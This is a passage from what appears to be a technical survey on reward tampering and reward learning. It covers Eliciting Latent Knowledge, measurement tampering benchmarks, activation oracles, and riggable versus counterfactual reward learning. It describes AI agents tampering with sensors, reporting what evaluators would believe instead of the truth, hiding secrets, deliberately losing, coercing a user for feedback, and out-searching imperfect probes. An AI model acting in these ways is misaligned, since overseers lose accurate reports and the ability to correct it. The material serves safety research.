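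"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that the predictor contains information about the true state. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the thief has left with it, it must have represented the tampering somewhere. The paper therefore proposes adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest reporter would supply the information that belief-based reward lacks.

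The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can see everything that happens and label the answers. The designers then hope the reporter will also be right about hard cases.

To examine this hope, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Two very different reporters fit the labels:

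- The direct translator looks through the predictor's variables, finds the diamond and converts its position into the human variable.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In the easy cases, people's conclusions are correct, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same training loss. When tampering is undetectable, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If tampering fooled the labellers in 100 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator would be penalised on those 100 and the human simulator on none. Training would then favour the simulator, much as feedback from a user who sees only a clean log favours hiding the errors.

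### Penalizing reporters that wait for the footage

Christiano and colleagues consider several training strategies and look for a counterexample to each. One is especially relevant to belief-based reward because it is meant to make the reporter depend on the state rather than the observation.

The predicted footage comes at the end of the predictor's computation. A reporter that needs the footage is suspect, because the predictor must compute where the diamond is before it can compute what the camera shows. So the designers let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor's computation to read, and penalize it for the total computation needed to produce those parts, plus its own.

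Suppose the predictor simulates events in order, using one unit of computation per simulated hour. In hour 2, a robber covers the camera with a fake screen and takes the diamond, and in hour 5 the screen rips and reveals the theft. The direct translator can answer after hour 2, but the human simulator has to wait until hour 5 because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft. They use 2 and 5 units, so the penalty on computation favours the direct translator.

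In the counterexample, the robber fixes the camera in hour 1 so that it will always show the diamond, and decides in hour 2 whether to take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter only has to work through hour 1, while the honest reporter has to work through both hours. The training data might include a case where the robber fixes the camera but then leaves the diamond alone. The first reporter answers that case correctly with less computation, so training can select it. It will still answer "safe" when a robber does take the diamond.

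This counterexample shows that the strategy could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy once they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they worry that a method that works on human-level systems may break soon afterwards, with little time to replace it. They left some ideas open, including a training set in which honest translation would be the fastest way to answer.

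Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the ambiguity into theorems, using causal influence diagrams. Everitt is one of the authors. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to its environment, and an evaluation simulator if it answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.
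- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.

The second result relies mainly on the strategy being indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, since such a strategy can obviously return any of them. The theorem is still useful because it narrows down where a solution could come from. Perfect labels on easy cases are not enough for a guarantee, so the strategy must favour honest agents on some other ground, such as what interpretability tools find inside them. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside one of the hardest parts of the problem.

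### When the model's concepts are replaced

Designers who have found the concept "diamond" in the model could lose it when the model improves. In the previous section, retraining kept the same two states but swapped the numbers that stood for them. A better model may instead have no counterpart to the old concept.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this case. An agent's ontology is the collection of states and objects in its model of the world. Suppose the designers gave an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and its model may not mention them. Its utility function takes the old states as inputs, so it assigns no value to any of the new ones. Until the agent resolves this, it cannot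 plan.

Defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because those inputs keep the same form whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this approach, partly because the agent may try to manipulate a reward signal.

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function U from the old states to the new ones. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the expected value of U under that distribution. Finding φ also requires a map in the other direction, and the two maps must let each model imitate the other. Translating a state across, applying an action there and translating the result back should give about the same prediction as applying the action directly. The predicted sensor readings should match too. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far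 apart two probability distributions are, and searches for the maps that minimize it.

In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from 10 runs of the search matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It splits the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is the desired result.

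The same map gives a less clear answer for other goals:

| Old goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third square of four | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

With the goal in the second row, the agent would go to the fourth square. That is correct if the designers meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". Neither model contains enough information to tell which they meant.

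The right end was easy to translate because it has a unique sensor reading, which identifies it in both models. With sensor tampering, by contrast, a goal area with a diamond and an empty one produce the same image. The actions could still help to tell them apart, since peeling off the tape has different results in the two cases.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to be written as explicit tables of probabilities, which a neural network does not provide. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI might reason about atoms where people reason about solid objects, or predict society from principles that never mention an individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy differences between its concepts and people's that people would not recognize as abstractions of any kind.

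### Measurement tampering detection in 2023

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to test such ideas on language models. It introduces four datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted examples include fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not happen. The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without true labels for the untrusted examples.

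Each example in the vault dataset, which is based on the SmartVault, is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that initially contains a diamond object. The program then prints the list's maximum shine, maximum hardness and description. In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that report shine and description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness.

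Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements. They scored its predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The middle column of the table shows the AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements are positive, which does not measure success at spotting fakes.

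| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Predicting the measurements | Telling real from fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really earned its target profit | 0.91 | Three techniques beat the baselines, but were far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | 0.75 | Two techniques beat the baselines, but remained well below the ceiling |
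| Function correctness | A program is correct, beyond passing its tests | 0.80 | No technique beat the baselines |

The ceiling was the performance of a model trained with the true labels. For the vault, Roger and colleagues report in their results section that every technique fell well short of the ceiling, but in their summary they say that four techniques came close to it.

One of the better techniques, and the best on the stories, uses failed tampering. An agent that has to fool three sensors will sometimes fool only two, and the disagreement between the sensors reveals the tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They then applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed, hoping it had learned to recognize signs of tampering. The text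 and function datasets contain no strong evidence of failed attempts, which may be why the technique did worse on them.

Training only on the trusted examples, the strategy Christiano and colleagues start with, could backfire. In the stories dataset, a probe trained that way scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes.

These models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers constructed the tampering themselves. No agent was trying to evade the detector, which Roger and colleagues named as a key limitation.

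### Reading language models in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly test whether an auditor can recover something a language model has learned but will not reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

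The best tools worked without looking inside the model. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. This and a similar method succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and for gender, where guessing would be right half the time. Tools that read the activations helped less. For the secret word, every tool largely failed when the auditor asked directly, but combining the prewritten start with a request for the word in another language improved the results.

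Cywiński and colleagues say the activation tools did worse because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the knowledge is in the network's weights but often absent from the activations the tools read. This may be less of a problem for an agent that plans with its beliefs, because it has to use them. In an earlier draft, the activation tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the narrow training data had left traces of it throughout the model. The advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

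The closest thing to the SmartVault's reporter is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles make things up and give vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and answer from that. A good answer is then weak evidence of what the other model believed. Four changes to the training, including better data and activations from more layers, made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

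Other research from 2026 found further weaknesses:

- *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that acquire blind spots for particular concepts through fine-tuning. An auditor could ask such an oracle about exactly the thing it has learned to miss.
- In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the confidence that some oracles express is almost unrelated, in their activations, to whether they are correct.
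- *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) covers systems that describe activations in words and learn from how well another model can rebuild the activations from the description. That training signal does not directly penalize a false sentence, so the researchers check the claims separately.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to draw out a model's hidden knowledge without reading its activations. During training, the model learns to answer under evaluators of varying quality. At deployment, the designers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, better than any it trained with. This might work if the model extrapolates from "better evaluator" to "the truth". But it could equally extrapolate to "a more careful person with the same camera", and labels from imperfect evaluators cannot rule that out.

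The highest scores come from a different task. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well language models recognize reward hacking in an agent's behaviour. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962, and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had 0.817. The four stronger detectors were nearly perfect on reward tampering but did worst on a small set of cases where the agent exploited its environment. These detectors would be useful against an agent that visibly edits its tests. But they judge the agent's behaviour, so they can detect tampering only if it looks like tampering, and Christiano and colleagues were concerned with plans that no observer could recognize.

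### Accurate beliefs may still be hard to find

The best reason for optimism is that an agent needs accurate beliefs to plan well. An agent that mistook its own fake diamonds for real ones would be bad at fetching diamonds. Friedl and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent that performs well under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. So as agents become more capable, their models should increasingly distinguish a diamond from a picture of one, at least where the difference affects what they do. The reward function needs to find only a few such facts in the model, and Christiano and colleagues note that people can reject a plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering happened.

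The honest agent and the evaluation simulator can have the same beliefs. Both may know that the vault is empty and differ only in which of their beliefs they report. A more accurate world model therefore does not favour the honest agent. It may even make honest reporting harder to obtain, because it can represent the evaluator's mistakes more precisely and may describe the world in less familiar terms.

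Finding the right belief in most cases is also not enough if the agent searches for plans that score well on the probe's output. Suppose a probe correctly rejects 99% of tampering plans, and any plan that gets past it scores higher than honest work. The agent will then tamper whenever at least one such plan gets through. If it considers 100 tampering plans and the probe's errors are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 plans it is above 99.99%. Real errors would not be independent, since similar plans tend to fool a probe in similar ways, so the probabilities could be considerably lower. They would still depend on how widely the agent searches, which a benchmark with a fixed set of examples does not measure.

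## Reward learning that the agent cannot steer

A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper with its feedback, but it also has no reason to seek good feedback or protect the user's ability to give it. A better agent would try to find out what the user wants without being able to choose the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what this requires.

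### Asking a parent

In their running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child earns 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can steer the answer depends on how the parents would respond:

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
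|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

To define these terms, let a history h be the full record of actions and observations in an episode. A learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after each complete history. Averaging the candidates with these probabilities as weights gives the expected reward function for that history,

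e(h) = the sum over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R.

A learning process is unriggable if, from every point in the episode, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The learning process of the child in the last row is riggable because asking the mother guarantees one reward function and asking the father guarantees the other.

Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition. An environment μ specifies how the world would respond to any sequence of actions, and the agent starts with a prior over environments. The learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η links environments to reward functions so that

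P(R | h, ρ) = the sum over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions then affect how much it learns about μ, but μ was settled before the agent acted. If the parents agree, η can assign the banker function to the world where both say "banker" and the doctor function to the world where both say "doctor".

No such rule exists for parents who answer independently. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker function while this world is still possible, so η must assign the banker function to this world. If the child instead hears "doctor" from the father, the same reasoning requires η to assign the doctor function to this world, and η cannot do both.

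Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's average belief about μ after an episode equals its belief beforehand, whatever the agent does. Everitt and Hutter use "uninfluenceable" for what Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable", meaning that the agent cannot push its expected beliefs in any direction.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can still misuse an unriggable process. In another example from the same paper, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess. Normally, on heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

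Uninfluenceability, the stronger condition, does not rule this out. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of possible environments, with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal behaviour, so the chess player's learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart under which the player also loses on purpose.

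For the independent parents, the construction assigns these reward functions:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Assigned reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and average to exactly the banker function. The mathematics works, but nobody intended to penalize a child for succeeding as a doctor when both parents recommended banking. Uninfluenceability guarantees that the agent cannot change which reward function is correct, but the designers still have to make sure that η assigns sensible reward functions.

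Designers can also make a riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward function after each action, so that the expected reward function stays the same as it would be under a default policy. This can produce the same odd mixtures, including negative weights on some of the original functions.

### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. An example is the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", with a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under either reward function.

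| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor function | 0 | 1 |

Both functions favour asking the father. But the child scores each action by the function that the action will produce, so asking the mother is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 1. The child asks the mother and incurs the penalty.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process is close to this situation. If a process is riggable, there is a last point in the episode at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. Call these R_1 after a and R_2 after a′. Now relabel all the candidate functions, keeping the learning process otherwise the same, so that each one scores a exactly 1 lower than a′:

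| | After action a | After action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled R_1 | 1 | 2 |
| Relabelled R_2 | −1 | 0 |

Action a leads to R_1 and a score of 1, while a′ leads to R_2 and a score of 0. The agent chooses a, although every candidate function scores a′ higher.

If the learning process is unriggable, an optimal agent never chooses a policy whose best outcome scores below the worst outcome of some other policy π under every candidate reward function. If it did, each function would have a threshold between those two scores. The expected reward function is the same under both policies, so the average threshold is too. Policy π always scores above the threshold and the chosen policy always scores below it, so π would have the higher expected score and the chosen policy would not be optimal.

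The theorem shows only that some relabelling would make a riggable agent throw away reward, not that every riggable agent does so. For example, without the penalty, the child who asks the mother loses no reward under either reward function.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a four-by-three grid. A pile of money lies directly north of the agent and a stethoscope directly south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it scores its actions by the average of the two functions.

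They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by following a fixed default policy of walking east. That policy leads to the mother, so the correct function is whatever she would say. They trained both agents 1,000 times per set-up with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. For the standard agent, the table gives the reward it assigns itself and the reward under the mother's function.

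| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own reward | Reward by the mother's function | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equal chances | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
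| In agreement, equal chances | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to hear her say it before the banker function counts in full. The detour wastes 0.4. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them both. The money is worth half of 10 as long as the agent hasn't asked. A designer could easily overlook this failure, because the agent hasn't deceived or coerced anyone.

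The example of the independent parents shows how an influenceable process can go wrong even if it is unriggable. The standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother.

That last comparison depends on the researchers' choice to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the father were right, the standard agent would have done well. The counterfactual agent's task was also easy, because to predict the outcome of the default policy it only had to predict one word from the mother.

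### Direct Bayesian learning

One way to get uninfluenceable learning is to define reward by what the user actually wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the reward at each step is

R_t = R(S_t; Θ*).

The agent never observes Θ*, the intended reward parameter, so it may not know how much reward it has earned even at the end of the episode. It starts with a prior P(Θ*) and treats feedback as evidence about Θ*. The likelihood P(D_t | Θ*, S_t) is the probability of each piece of feedback given what the user wants and the state of the world. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the agent's updated belief about Θ*.

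In the diagram for this agent, Θ* has arrows to both the feedback and the rewards. The feedback no longer affects the rewards through a naive reward model, only through the agent's later actions. The agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is therefore to make it more informative.

The same conclusion follows from probability theory. The agent's expected posterior, averaged over all the feedback d that a policy π might bring, is

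the sum over d of P(d | π) × P(Θ* | d, π) = P(Θ*).

The right-hand side does not depend on π, because the agent's actions cannot change what the user wants. The agent can plan to become more certain about what the user wants, but it cannot plan to become more certain that the user wants rocks in particular.

A direct Bayesian learner is also more careful than a TI-ignoring agent about irreversible plans. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent predicts that the user will want a million diamonds and no more. If its current reward function counts diamonds, a TI-ignoring agent starts the process anyway, because it ignores the user's later objection. A direct Bayesian learner treats the expected objection as evidence about Θ* and may hold back. It also has a reason to preserve the user's ability to give feedback.

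These advantages depend on the likelihood being correct.

### What the fool's answer is worth

In the task with the expert and the fool, suppose the user wants diamonds, nobody has spoken yet, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. What the agent learns from the fool depends on its likelihood function.

**It knows that he always says "rock".** His answer then tells it nothing, so the belief stays at 0.5.

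**It predicts that he will say "rock", but updates as if he were right 90% of the time.** Its belief in rocks then rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the agent knows this before it asks. Its expected belief after asking is 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the learning is riggable. A rock is worth 0.5 to it before the conversation and 0.9 afterwards, so with three or more actions it does better by asking the fool first than by gathering rocks at once. Designers could build this agent by accident, by training the part that predicts people's answers on data but writing the rule for interpreting them by hand.

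**It believes that the expert and the fool are each right 90% of the time.** After the expert says "diamond", its belief in diamonds is 0.9. If the fool then says "rock", the belief falls back to

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

This third agent uses the same likelihood to predict answers and to interpret them, so by its own calculations it cannot steer its beliefs. After hearing the expert, it expects the fool to say "diamond" with probability 0.82, which would raise its belief to about 0.99, and "rock" with probability 0.18. Its expected belief after asking the fool is still 0.9, but in reality the fool says "rock" every time.

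After hearing the expert, the agent has five actions left, and each attempt at a diamond still has a 25% chance of success. If it goes straight for diamonds, its expected reward is 5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.125. If it first asks for a second opinion, its expected reward is 4 × 0.2925 = 1.17, where 0.2925 is the average value of its best action once it has heard the answer. So it asks, and under its likelihood it has no reason to prefer the expert to the fool. If it picks the fool, it hears "rock", now values a rock at 0.5 and an attempt at a diamond at 0.125, and spends its remaining four actions gathering rocks. The user gets no diamonds, even though the agent had no motive to tamper and was trying to find out what he wanted.

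Repetition makes this worse. If an agent starts at 0.5 and treats each statement as independent evidence, then after the fool says "rock" five times, it considers rocks 59,049 times as likely as diamonds. When the expert then says "diamond", the ratio falls only to 6,561. The agent now sees almost no value in further feedback and has little reason left to protect the user's ability to correct it.

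### What the user would have said

Counterfactual reward learning replaces the question of what the user wants with the question of what the user would have said in other circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions to an agent about an envelope:

- Maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward function that somebody will write in it an hour from now.
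- Maximize the reward function that somebody would have written in it an hour from now if we had not turned you on.

An agent following the second instruction can write the message itself. Under the other two, it has nothing to steer. It can still write in the envelope under the third, but that does not change what somebody would have written without the agent's interference.

The same idea works for any learning process. Choose a policy π_safe in advance. For each environment μ, work out the histories that π_safe would produce there and the reward functions that the learning process would infer from them:

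P(R | η, μ) = the sum over h of P(h | π_safe, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

This is a rule from environments to reward functions, as the definition of uninfluenceable learning requires, even if the original process was riggable.

Everitt and Hutter give an algorithm. To evaluate a candidate policy, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the states and the feedback that the candidate policy would lead to.
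2. It uses these, along with what it has already seen, to update its beliefs about the user and the environment.
3. It predicts the feedback, D̃, that the user would have given if π_safe had chosen every action from the start.
4. It passes D̃ to an ordinary reward model, which returns a reward parameter Θ̃.
5. It scores the predicted states from step 1 with R(S_t; Θ̃) and adds up the scores.

The matching diagram is a twin network, with two copies of most nodes. One copy represents what actually happens, and the other represents what would have happened under π_safe. The copies share the starting state and Θ*. Each reward depends on the actual state, S_t, and on the hypothetical feedback, D̃. The agent's first action has an arrow to the actual S_2, so the agent can earn reward by moving diamonds. No arrows lead from this action to D̃, because π_safe chooses all the actions in the hypothetical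 copy.

In the version of the grid with the expert and the fool, suppose π_safe stays in the left half, where it can reach the expert but not the fool. The agent then scores everything by what the expert would have said. If the user wants diamonds, asking the fool and then gathering a rock scores 0, as it does for a direct Bayesian learner with the right likelihood. The agent loses this protection if π_safe visits the fool.

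Both designs extend current-reward-function optimization to the learning process. The agent updates its estimate of the right reward function from later evidence, but it interprets that evidence with its current learning rule. It therefore gains nothing by replacing the rule with one that would produce a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

### What the safe policy costs

With the counterfactual design, the designers don't have to write a likelihood for feedback that the agent has corrupted. If π_safe never corrupts anything, the reward model can treat D̃ as uncorrupted. The design is also less sensitive to how the agent represents Θ*. If the agent swapped its internal labels for "wants rocks" and "wants diamonds" throughout its model, a separately written reward rule for direct learning would score the wrong objects. The counterfactual agent would still predict that the user says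 "diamond", so the reward model, which receives only that word, would be unaffected.

But the agent needs a model it can use to predict what would have happened if the past had been different. Everitt and Hutter expect this computation to be about as demanding as full Bayesian inference. They suggest training π_safe in a sandboxed simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level. For question-answering systems, they point to a simpler method of Armstrong's, which randomizes whether anyone reads the answer. The cases in which nobody reads it provide direct evidence of what happens without the system's influence.

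A counterfactual agent may also ignore corrections. Real feedback affects its objective only by changing its prediction of the feedback the user would have given under π_safe. If its model does not connect the two, the user's objections have no effect. Even with a good model, the agent may discount an objection that depends on what it has actually done. Suppose it builds a heap of diamonds that blocks the fire exit, and the user tells it to stop. Under π_safe there would have been no heap to object to, so his objection counts only if the agent can infer something from it about the feedback he would have given there. A very cautious π_safe makes manipulation unlikely, but it also leaves out many of the situations that the agent most needs feedback about.

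Some loss of flexibility may be unavoidable. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

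### The motive to find out more

Neither design removes the agent's motive to make the feedback more informative. In the grid, that motive can be strong. An agent that gives rocks and diamonds equal probability and has 100 actions expects a reward of 100 × 0.5 = 50 from gathering rocks. If it first uses one action to get a reliable answer, it can gather rocks when the user wants rocks and try for diamonds when he wants diamonds. That averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 per action, or 61.875 over the remaining 99, which is nearly 12 more than it expects from gathering rocks without asking.

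Everitt and Hutter raise the possibility that an agent would question people forcefully. Suppose the user in the grid would rather not answer. Θ* only covers rocks and diamonds, so the agent loses only time by locking him in until he answers. The agent has no preference about which answer he gives, and its learning is still perfectly uninfluenceable.

An agent with a broader prior would do better, because it would think people very likely dislike being locked in and would count this against the plan. A good likelihood would also treat answers given under pressure as less reliable, which makes forcing them less worthwhile. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on the designers having already given the agent a lot of information about human values and behaviour. A guarantee against coercion would depend on the probabilities in the diagram, unlike the guarantee against steering, which comes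 from the diagram's structure.

### Why the agent cannot learn the likelihood by watching

Everitt and Hutter conclude that the designers have to specify the likelihood. The agent cannot learn from experience how reliable each kind of feedback is. It observes what people say, so it can learn how often they say "diamond" in a given situation. But the likelihood also depends on what they want, Θ*, which the agent never observes.

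If half of all users want diamonds and the expert says "diamond" about half of them, he may be telling the truth every time or naming the wrong object every time. Both accounts predict the same answers, so the agent cannot tell which is true by collecting more data. A fool who says "rock" about every user is slightly easier to detect. If the agent is sure that some users want diamonds, it can infer that his answers carry little information, but this inference relies on a prior that the designers supplied.

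Tampered feedback is particularly hard to handle. When a robot presses its own feedback button by banging its head against a wall, the record contains a press. To discount it, the agent needs to know that a press caused by a wall is not evidence of what the user wants. The designers would have to include that fact in the likelihood, along with a similar one for every other way of corrupting feedback, including ways they have not thought of.

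### Preferences and mistakes

Human behaviour is ambiguous even without tampering. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer from perfect knowledge of how a person acts in every situation. They describe the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer has to recover both R and p from the behaviour p(R).

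Their first theorem is almost trivial: any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For any behaviour, one can define a planner that always produces it, whatever the reward function. A user who always picks up diamonds could be any of the following:

- a competent planner who likes diamonds
- a planner who gets everything backwards and hates diamonds
- a creature of habit with no preferences at all

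An agent that serves the second person should keep diamonds away from him. A related result about corrupted rewards shows that, for any policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation is not much simpler than the others, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function has to contain the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The creature of habit is about as simple as the behaviour, since it adds only a reward function of zero everywhere. The backwards planner needs only two more minus signs than the competent one. A realistic account of a person, with particular values and biases, contains more information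 than the behaviour alone and is therefore longer.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. The two researchers acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. But a language designed to favour the right account would already contain the assumption that the observer was supposed to do without.

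They conclude that preferences can be learned only with normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the person's values or rationality that no observation can supply. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally. Existing methods also rely on them. Some assume that people usually choose the better option and make random errors, and others model specific biases, such as a preference for immediate rewards. In the fool example, the normative assumption is that the expert tells the truth.

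Counterfactual learning partly avoids the problem because the agent only has to predict what the user would say, which can be observed, and does not have to separate his values from his mistakes. But the designers then assume that what people say while π_safe is running reflects what they want. A user who can't see what is happening may give misleading feedback even if the agent has not influenced him.

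Another response is to accept that the first likelihood will be wrong and make it easy to correct. Everitt and Hutter suggest a direct Bayesian learner that is TI-ignoring only about the likelihood, so it plans as if the current likelihood will stay in force. It would still have an incentive to seek informative feedback, but none to stop the designers from replacing the rule for interpreting that feedback. This seems the most practical response, since designers are much more likely to notice and fix a bad likelihood than to write a perfect one. Like other TI-ignoring agents, though, the learner would not protect what it ignores, so the designers would have to make sure that nobody else can change the likelihood.

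### Recent algorithms

Algorithms from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the problem. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) deals with bias in the human ratings that companies use to train language models. People may prefer longer answers whether or not they are better, and a reward model trained on their choices then rewards length. The paper aims for a reward model that would give an answer the same score if only its length were different. It's hard to turn a 100-word answer into an otherwise identical 50-word one, so the training uses a weaker requirement, that the scores be statistically independent of length.

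This corrects one known error in the likelihood. Designers can apply it to any feature they can name and measure, but it doesn't help with biases they haven't identified. The requirement could also discard real information if longer answers are more often correct. "Counterfactual" here refers to changing a feature of the answer, and the method involves no safe policy.

*CRED* (2026) is closer to direct Bayesian learning. It maintains a probability distribution over the weights that a person gives to different features of a robot's behaviour. It samples many possible sets of weights, keeps a diverse selection, and computes how the robot would behave if each set were the true one. It uses these trajectories in questions about which behaviour the person prefers. "Counterfactual" here means behaviour under a different hypothesis about what the person wants.

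Choosing questions that distinguish between the hypotheses is a benign form of the information-seeking motive, because the algorithm can only ask the person to compare trajectories. But the answer to an informative question can be unreliable, and the belief still depends on the assumed link between what people choose and what they value.

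## Asking for feedback on behaviour the agent has not carried out

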